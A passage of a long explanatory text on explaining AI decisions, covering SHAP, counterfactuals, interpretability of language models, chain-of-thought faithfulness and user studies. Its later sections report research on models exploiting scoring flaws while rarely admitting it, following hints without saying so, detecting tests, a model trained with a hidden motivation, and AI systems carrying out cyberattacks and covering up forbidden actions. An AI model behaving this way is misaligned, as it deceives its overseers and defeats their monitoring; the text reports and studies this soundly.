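The shares sum to −0.40, the difference between the applicant's 0.10 and the average of 0.50. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that an absent input get no share, and that an input's share not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They proved that, among explanations that add up contributions, only Shapley values meet all three requirements. LIME's −0.20 and −0.25 sum to −0.45, so they fail local accuracy.

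The proof is a good reason to prefer SHAP to an arbitrary weighting, but it does not specify what "average" and "known" mean, and analysts can reasonably define them differently.

The analyst has to choose a group of people to average over. If the analyst compares the applicant with approved customers, whose average might be 0.80, the shares must account for a drop of 0.70. On a scorecard, SHAP (with inputs treated as independent) multiplies an input's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If the average applicant owes £5,000, the debts account for −10 × (8 − 5) = −30 points, although the scorecard took off 80. Both figures are correct, because the first is relative to an average applicant and the second to someone who owes nothing.

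To compute a prediction with only income "known", a program must fill in the debts. It can average over the debts of people with a similar income, or over everyone's debts. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the first way but allow the second as an approximation, which assumes that the inputs are independent. The second way is easier, but it can test the model on unrealistic combinations, such as a cleaner's income with a surgeon's mortgage.

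The first way, averaging over similar people, can credit a feature the model never uses. Suppose a model uses income and ignores postcode, but everyone with a low income lives in the same postcode. The average prediction is 0.50, but it is 0.20 for someone known to have a low income or to live in that postcode. Averaging over similar people gives income and postcode −0.15 each, while averaging over everyone gives income the full −0.30 and postcode 0. An investigator looking for discrimination by neighbourhood would reach opposite conclusions from the two results, so a SHAP value is hard to interpret without knowing how the analyst computed it.

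Averaging over orders also hides how the inputs combine. If their separate effects had simply added up, the loan applicant would have had a probability of 0.25. The model took off another 0.15 because low income and high debts occurred together, and SHAP splits that amount equally between the two. Bringing her debts down to a typical level would raise her probability by 0.30, so the debts' share of −0.225 does not predict the effect of that change.

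The number of sets of inputs doubles with every extra input, so a model with 20 inputs has more than a million of them. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the input grows, so analysts use shortcuts. Kernel SHAP fits a weighted sum to altered copies of the case being explained, as LIME does, but derives the weights from Shapley's rule. Tree SHAP exploits the structure of models made of decision trees. The results suit data scientists and the staff who check a bank's models, but someone usually has to turn them into sentences before an applicant sees them.

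### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

A loan applicant may care less about how much each factor contributed to her score than about what would have got her the loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what would have changed the decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 and tells her that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. This explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, so the bank can give it without revealing the model's internal workings or expecting her to understand them.

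They had three purposes in mind: helping people understand a decision, giving them grounds to contest it, and showing them what to change next time. A counterfactual explanation takes the values that led to a score and gives other values that would have led to a different score, with everything else held constant. Ideally it alters as little as possible. A program can find one by searching for the altered application x′ that minimises

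λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures how far the altered application is from the real one. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises large changes. The program raises λ until the result is close enough to the target. A common choice of distance is

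d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how much it typically varies between people. Without this division, a change of £1,000 in income would count as a thousand times larger than a change of one year in a job.

On the scorecard above, the applicant is 60 points short. She could close the gap by earning £15,000 more or owing £6,000 less. If the median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and £3,000 for debt, the distances are 1.5 for income and 2.0 for debt. The program would report the change with the shorter distance, an income of £45,000. Many people would find it far easier to pay off £6,000 than to raise their income by half, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals and considering which facts a person can change.

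The advice can fail because it assumes that everything else stays constant. Suppose the applicant finds a new job at £45,000. She gains 60 points for income but loses the 60 she had for six years in her old job, so she still scores 540 and the bank refuses her again. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating such linked changes together, which would have caught this problem. The advice can also fail if the bank replaces its model before she reapplies.

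A counterfactual can also leave out the reason that matters most to a regulator. If a lender's model deducted points for being a woman, the smallest change that would get a rejected woman approved might still be a higher income, and the letter explaining her rejection would never mention sex. The counterfactual can help her plan her next step, but someone investigating the lender would need to change the recorded sex on many applications and compare the results.

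### Reading a language model's internal activity

These methods are harder to use on the large language models behind chatbots. The input may run to thousands of words, the output is also long, and swapping one word at a time reveals little about why a model wrote a computer program one way rather than another. Interpretability researchers therefore study the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and try to establish what they represent. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of these numbers, called an activation, which later layers use to compute the next word.

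The smallest unit to examine is a neuron, which produces a single number. Early researchers found many neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata recounts the best-known case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*: a single neuron in an image model became active for cats' faces and also for the front ends of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in each neuron.

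Researchers responded by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of numbers and almost every a is zero. Researchers call these patterns features, a word they also use for inputs such as income. They label a feature, for example as "rhymes" or "legal language", after reading the texts in which it is most active. A circuit is a set of features or neurons that influence one another to produce a behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active first and increased the activity of features that led to the answer, Austin. The researchers then altered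 the intermediate features to check whether the answer changed as they expected from the circuit.

The labels take expert work, and a dictionary can lack an entry for what matters. Anthropic researchers tried to produce readable text directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with copies of the model under study. One copy takes an activation and writes a description of it. Another takes only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

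1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. Copies that had learned only to summarise text scored 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers tested some descriptions by changing them, because a description can score highly without being true. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had started the second, the description mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with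 "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time.

The method has already helped to trace a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a non-native speaker, which led staff to training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic also reports that 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark produced descriptions that referred to being tested, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Test results are misleading if a model behaves well only when it detects a test.

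In a harder trial, Anthropic trained a small Claude model to have a hidden motivation, and automated auditors had to identify it. The auditors succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools. The descriptions also contain invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Staff can catch that kind of error by rereading the text, but they have no similar record for checking claims about the model's internal processing, so they look for recurring themes and seek confirmation by other methods. Each activation takes hundreds of tokens to describe, so reading every step of a long conversation is impractical.

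Other researchers have looked for outputs that are easier to check. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) describes a model trained to write example texts that strongly produce a given internal pattern. Anyone with the original model can run it on the examples and see whether the pattern appears. The examples activated 89% of the sparse-autoencoder features held out of training. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports a preliminary result on an improved "lens", a calculation that takes little compute and turns a middle layer's activation into a list of related words.

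In the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire studied the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.

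Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and it contributed "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once. If these results hold up across models, researchers can skip the second network and its errors. They would still have to combine thousands of readable parts into an account of one decision, because a list of parts would help a refused applicant no more than a list of weights. Plausible labels also need testing, since Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several standard methods produce convincing explanations even for untrained networks.

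### The reasoning a model writes before it answers

Many language models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they give an answer. Developers train models to do this mainly because it improves answers to hard problems. A model computes each new word from all the words before it, so the written steps can affect the answer. The chain of thought is therefore a better candidate for an explanation than what a model writes if a user asks "why?" afterwards, because that later text need not draw on the computation that produced the answer.

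If a bank used a language model to assess applications, an employee could read the model's chain of thought and see that it discussed the wrong woman's debts. This would require no second model or training in statistics. Developers also run automatic monitors over the chain of thought to catch cheating or other misbehaviour. But outsiders can read only what the developer releases, and some companies show users only a summary.

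A model's written reasoning may omit much of what produced its answer, because the model can solve part of a problem in its activations without writing it down. Models appear to be doing this more. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

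### Anthropic's change of priorities

In a post on 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its original aim, which was to fully explain neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts. The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes models at a coarser level. Translating activations into text is proving workable, but it has so far been difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms.

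One reason Lindsey gives for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. Monitors that read only a model's text may miss more problems, which makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly. Another reason is that AI systems have misbehaved outside the laboratory. Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and organisations and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what in the situation led a model to act as it did, and the public needs an account it can follow. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that inspect activations, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

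Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that one influence on the change was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested.

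Two of the largest developers have thus prioritized narrower, more practical goals over a full explanation of their models. This is a reasonable use of scarce researchers, but it puts outsiders at a disadvantage. Anyone who can see a chain of thought can read it, but inspecting activations requires the model's internal numbers, which most leading developers do not release. Outside researchers can examine several open models using code and trained tools released by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. A bank or regulator investigating a closed model would have to rely on its developer for both the model and the explanation.

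| Method | Access needed | Cost | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard or short rule list | The model itself | Very low per decision; effort goes into building it | Applicants, loan officers, courts |
| LIME | Ability to query the model | Often thousands of queries per explanation | Analysts deciding whether to trust a model |
| SHAP | Ability to query the model, plus background data | Exact values double in cost with each input; shortcuts are cheaper | Data scientists and model checkers |
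| Counterfactual explanation | Ability to query the model, plus a measure of distance | A search for each person | Applicants planning a next step or an appeal |
| Features, neurons and circuits | The model's internal numbers | High; expert work, often with AI agents | Interpretability researchers |
| Text descriptions of activations | The model's internal numbers | High; hundreds of tokens per activation | Safety testers and investigators |
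| Written reasoning | The text, if the developer shows it | Little beyond running the model | Users, deployers and automatic monitors |

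## Are the explanations accurate, and do they help people?

Nobody knows a black-box model's true reasons for a decision, so researchers test indirectly whether an explanation matches them. They alter the model or its inputs and see whether the explanation changes as it should, or they compare several explanations of the same decision. The results are poor enough that a bank, for example, can't assume its explanation tool accurately describes its model. To test separately whether explanations help the people who read them, researchers give the same task to groups with and without explanations.

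### Heat maps of scrambled networks

Explanations of image models are often saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on anything the model has learned. They replaced the weights of a network trained to recognise objects in photographs with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Once every layer was random, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that reflected its reasons should have changed completely.

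Plain gradient maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would alter the score, changed when the researchers scrambled the network, and so did maps from a method called GradCAM. But maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however much of the network they scrambled. With some methods, the numbers in the map changed sign, yet a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using any model, and its output looked strikingly like some of the maps.

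*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that a method's result on the test depends on the task. When pictures contained two objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified version of the test. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks. Passing is also weak evidence that a method is accurate, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. The experiments do show that maps shouldn't be judged by eye, because a viewer compares the map with the object in the picture, not with what the network computed.

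### Conflicting explanations of one decision

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

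The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on data about defendants, borrowers, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

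Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know. Some disagreement between explanations is harmless. LIME and SHAP gave different numbers for the refused loan applicant because they calculate different things, but both ranked her debts as the most important reason. Disagreement is a problem when the methods rank different reasons first and a bank has to choose one for its letter to the applicant.

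Choosing the more faithful explanation would settle the matter if researchers agreed on how to measure faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures are simple to state. Let s be the model's score for the decision it made, and R the set of reasons that the explanation lists. Then

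sufficiency = s(full application) − s(application with only R),

comprehensiveness = s(full application) − s(application without R).

A good explanation has low sufficiency, meaning the score barely changes when the model is given only the listed reasons, and high comprehensiveness, meaning the score falls sharply when those reasons are removed. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 0.9 probability of refusal, and either her missed payments or her large debts would be enough to produce that score. Her letter lists only the missed payments. Keeping only those leaves the score at 0.9, so sufficiency is 0, which is excellent. Removing them also leaves the score at 0.9, so comprehensiveness is 0, which is very poor.

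Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on the explanation's purpose. If this applicant clears her missed payments and reapplies, the bank will refuse her again because of her debts, so comprehensiveness matters more to her. They examined the notices that US lenders must send after a refusal, and found that this setting justified some choices in a bank's proposed procedure but left others open, such as whom to compare the applicant with. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), revolving credit became the leading reason for a poor score when the comparison group was approved applicants with a similar history of late payment.

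Even a single method can give different explanations for the same decision. SHAP fills in "unknown" inputs from other people's records, usually a random sample. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran it on the same model and the same refused loan. The first run gave loan size, existing credit lines and loan length as the top three reasons. The second gave savings, the state of the applicant's current account and credit history.

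How often the leading reason changes between runs depends on the data. With samples of 100 records, a size widely used in SHAP's tutorials, the leading reason for a neural network's predictions kept its place in 96% to 97% of runs on two small datasets. On a credit dataset of 45,000 people, two runs gave different leading reasons 42.9% of the time. A better way of choosing the sample reduced this to 32.0%. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the method several times and reporting the spread. A bank could instead reuse one fixed sample to keep its letters consistent, but the reason given to an applicant would still depend on which records happened to be in that sample.

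People can also manipulate explanation tools so that a biased model appears fair.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

The reasons in a refusal letter also depend on which model the bank trained. Training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so two runs on the same records produce different models. Researchers call a collection of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime.

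Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured how much the reasons for a prediction differ between models, using three datasets about credit cards, loans and car insurance. For each dataset, they trained the best model 100 times, changing only the random numbers. They also collected the best 3% of 1,224 models with various designs and settings. They used Shapley values to explain the predictions for 1,000 people, with the same samples for every model, so any difference in the reasons came from the models.

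| Average chance that two equally good models disagree | Credit cards | Loans | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design: different top three reasons | 51.1% | 35.6% | 43.4% |
| Same design: a top-five reason changes direction | 9.3% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Various designs: different top three reasons | 79.4% | 59.9% | 76.6% |
| Various designs: a top-five reason changes direction | 54.9% | 29.0% | 23.6% |

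When a reason changes direction, it helps the applicant under one model and counts against her under another. The decisions were more stable. With a cut-off that accepted half of the applicants, two models disagreed about between 4.35% and 12.7% of people. Models could confidently predict the same outcome from different inputs, so a confident prediction did not guarantee stable reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) traces the largest differences in explanations to the random starting weights.

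Equally accurate models can rely on different inputs because many inputs carry overlapping information. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data, even though gender influenced one model and the other used variables such as income and tax history. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues more generally that when two incompatible explanations imply the same observations, collecting more observations of the same kind cannot show which is true. A regulator who tests only accuracy would therefore pass both credit models, but changing the recorded gender on applications would reveal the difference.

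Researchers have tried to make explanations more consistent. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) reports that explanations agree more when developers combine several models into one. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training. More consistent explanations would spare applicants some confusion, but they can still be wrong.

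An explanation that is faithful to the bank's model remains true of that model, even if the reasons would have been different under another model. Brunet and colleagues undermine the idea that the data determined those reasons. If an equally accurate model would not have used an applicant's postcode, the bank chose to count it, perhaps unknowingly, and can be asked to defend that choice. The choice of model also affects applicants who act on an explanation. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this research, notes that counterfactual advice (what to change to get a different decision) based on one model often fails under another.

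### What written reasoning leaves out

Language models allow a more direct test, because many of them write out their reasoning. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer, and check whether the model's answer changes. *CRoS* (2026) uses wrong hints on questions that the model had answered correctly without help, so a switch to the hinted answer is good evidence that the hint caused it. Faithfulness is then

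(switches where the reasoning admits the hint's influence) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic ran a similar test with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a scoring flaw rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

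*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), the largest recent measurement, examines models' reasoning and their final answers separately. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with misleading hints and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint. Words related to the hint appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who saw only the answers would have missed the hint's influence about two-thirds of the time. GPT-OSS-120B was the most extreme case, with such words in its reasoning in 93.0% of cases but in none of its 819 answers.

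How often models acknowledged a hint in their answers also depended on the kind of hint. When they deferred to a professor, they usually said so in the answer. When they used material that the prompt presented as leaked or stolen, words referring to it appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 62.7% of cases. Young suggests that this comes from training that rewards only the final answer, rather than from deliberate deception.

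The finding that reasoning mentions the hint in nearly 88% of cases can't be fairly compared with Anthropic's 25% and 39%, because the methods differ too much. Young searched for keywords, including "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which could easily appear in reasoning that doesn't acknowledge the hint. Young also cites a companion study in which the choice of classifier alone changed measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models from nine families and found that faithfulness varied by 50 percentage points between them, so one model's figure is a poor predictor of another's.

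Hint tests cover only influences that researchers plant. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, studied ordinary reasoning about mathematics problems. They cut the reasoning off after each step and had the model finish it 50 times from there. If a step matters, including it should sharply raise the chance of reaching the original answer. On one geometry problem, a sentence proposing to check the set-up for errors made no difference. A very similar sentence, about a possible error in one point's coordinates, raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

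A reader could not have told those two sentences apart, and AI judges did not do much better. Capable judges beat a simple baseline at picking out the important steps but fell well short of the best score that noise in the measurements allowed. The experiment also gives some evidence that written reasoning affects the answer, since almost every response to the hardest problems contained at least one step that changed the likely answer. However, developers report that the written reasoning of some newer models has become less useful for monitoring.

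Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model's stated reasons can support accountability even if it produces them after the fact, because people who judge an account can never see the inner processes behind it. In their experiments, training three models on rules that excused unfair behaviour shifted the stated reasons from safety towards self-interest, so the reasons held clues about the training data. Such clues are useful to an auditor looking for a pattern, but they do not help a borrower whose letter gives the wrong reason and who, unlike a court hearing a false account, may have no other evidence to compare it with.

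### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin would avoid these problems by using readable models for high-stakes decisions. Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* points out that explanations can be misleading and that complicated models make input errors harder to notice. COMPAS can use more than 130 items of information about a defendant, and a typing error in one of them can change the score without anyone seeing why.

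Rudin disputes the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate, reasoning that if a great many models predict an outcome about equally well, which also complicates post-hoc explanation, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well. The vendor would then have to show that the extra complexity improves performance.

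For data that fits in a table, the evidence mostly supports Rudin's view. A program Rudin helped to develop found a rule list about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts a new arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences, and otherwise predicts none. Dressel and Farid found that a model with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, did as well as COMPAS.

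*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) compared models that predict which pneumonia patients will die. One was an additive model, which draws a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs. Each model's score was the probability that it ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. The additive model scored 0.857, a black box made of many decision trees 0.846, and plain logistic regression 0.843.

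The readable model also rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatic patients in danger. The doctors could see the asthma term and remove it, but a black box could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

Some newer evidence points the other way. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large neural network outperformed carefully tuned tree-based models on average across datasets of up to 10,000 records. The gain for any particular lender may be small, but it can still matter. If a bank decides a million applications a year, an extra half a percentage point of accuracy means 5,000 more correct decisions.

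Readability is harder to achieve and to verify with images. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with learned examples, such as a particular species' wing. Its accuracy came within 3.5 percentage points of that of similar black boxes. But Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in 2021 that parts the network scores as alike may not look alike to a person, and then the comparison explains very little. For open-ended text, the options are to use a black box, leave the work to people, or not do it at all.

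Multiplicity also affects readable models. Brunet and colleagues show mathematically that when two inputs are strongly correlated, equally good linear models can give the same input opposite signs. A scorecard shows the actual reasons for its result, a large advantage over an unreliable explanation, but another scorecard fitted to the same records might have shown different reasons. Rudin's rule still seems right as a starting point for credit, benefits and sentencing, where the data are mostly tables and the decisions are serious.

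### Do people decide better with explanations?

Even an unfaithful explanation might be worth having if it helped people make better decisions. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a sceptical blog post about the field, raises this as the pragmatic case for explanation. Testing it requires measuring decisions, because a user can be satisfied with an explanation that leads her to the wrong answer, but many researchers measure something easier. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles on user studies, notes that earlier work has assessed explanations by users' trust and satisfaction as well as by their task performance.

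In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked a total of 3,800 participants, across several experiments, to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two inputs or eight. Some participants saw how the model weighted each input, while others saw only its prediction. Those shown the workings of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict, so they had understood it. But they did not follow its advice more closely, and people who saw a model's workings were worse at correcting its large errors on unusual apartments. The researchers attributed this to information overload, and a later experiment suggested that drawing attention to an apartment's odd features could reduce the problem.

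In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose tasks on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate, so that each could catch the other's mistakes. About 1,600 online workers judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On some tasks, people working with the system did better than either did alone. Adding explanations to a display of the system's confidence brought no further improvement and made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

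Pooled results are similar. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Providing explanations made no significant difference. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a modest positive correlation between explainability and trust, though higher trust is good only if the system is trustworthy.

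Chatbots' explanations seem to have the same effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when they saw links to sources or visible inconsistencies within the explanation. A fluent explanation mostly encourages readers to believe the answer, but sources and inconsistencies give them something to check.

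Explanations have improved decisions in some experiments. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues gave 48 factory workers an AI system for spotting faulty electronic products. Some workers saw only a score, while others also saw a heat map of the suspected fault. Those who saw the heat map had a balanced accuracy 7.7 percentage points higher, a measure that counts faulty and sound products equally. In a second experiment with 113 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the gain was 4.7 points.

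In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) studied how the effort of checking an AI system's answers affects reliance on them, using 731 people who solved mazes with the system's help. On hard mazes, an explanation that made the suggested route easy to verify reduced reliance on wrong answers. On easy mazes it did not, because people could check the answer almost as quickly by themselves. A heat map on a circuit board helps in the same way, because the worker can look at the marked spot for a scratch. A loan officer who reads that an applicant's debts lowered her score gains much less, unless he also opens her file and checks whether the debts are hers.

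### Medicine and the search for faults

Doctors often can't check an explanation as easily as a factory worker can. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) describes a heat map that highlights part of a lung in an X-ray. The map shows where the model found something useful but not what it found, which might be fluid, the outline of the heart or an irrelevant mark on the image. Doctors tend to assume the model used whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot justify an individual diagnosis to a doctor or patient, and that hospitals should instead rely on thorough testing in many groups of patients.

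An experiment two years later supported much of their concern. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians diagnosed correctly 73.0% of the time. A reliable model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A model the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations often highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, but this did not reliably make clinicians wary.

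More persuasive explanations may increase the risk. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025) reports a study in which 63 doctors estimated how much blood to order before surgery, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's recommendation. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), they averaged 0.50 with the recommendation alone, 0.61 with SHAP values, and 0.73 with both SHAP values and an explanation in clinical terms. The study measured acceptance, so it does not show that the doctors' orders became more accurate.

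Ghassemi and colleagues do accept that explanations can help developers and auditors find faults in a model. For example, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) studied networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly but did much worse on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the image, which differed between the hospitals that supplied the positive and negative cases. The researchers then altered those parts of the images and confirmed that the networks were relying on them.

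A developer can use an imperfect explanation in this way because she can test what it suggests, whereas a patient can only accept or reject it. But Shanklin and colleagues point out that an unfaithful explanation can lead a developer to investigate the wrong cause, and Krishna and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists misunderstood interpretability tools and could not use them effectively to debug models. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and other colleagues found that the methods they tested helped little when people did not already know which fault to look for, especially if it was barely visible, such as a slight blur in the background. Developers therefore still need to test their models on data from other places, where a drop in performance may reveal a fault even if nobody has guessed its cause.

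## What do AI developers and public bodies disclose, and what do they keep back?

A developer can test its own model as thoroughly as it likes, but a bank that licenses the model, a journalist who suspects it of bias and a regulator who must judge it depend largely on what the developer releases. The largest developers now publish long accounts of how they tested a model, but much less about what they trained it on, how much computing power they used or how people use it.

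### Datasheets, model cards, system cards and safety frameworks

Manufacturers of electronic components supply a datasheet with each part, listing its characteristics and recommended uses. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed doing the same for training data. Each datasheet would contain answers to a standard set of questions, including why someone collected the data, whom it covers, whether those people consented and which uses are unsuitable. In the loan example, the bank would learn from the datasheet that the repayment records came from other lenders' customers, and could then ask whether those customers resemble its own.

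Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a page or two describing a trained model's intended uses, test data, results and known limits. They wanted developers to report error rates separately for groups such as women and men.

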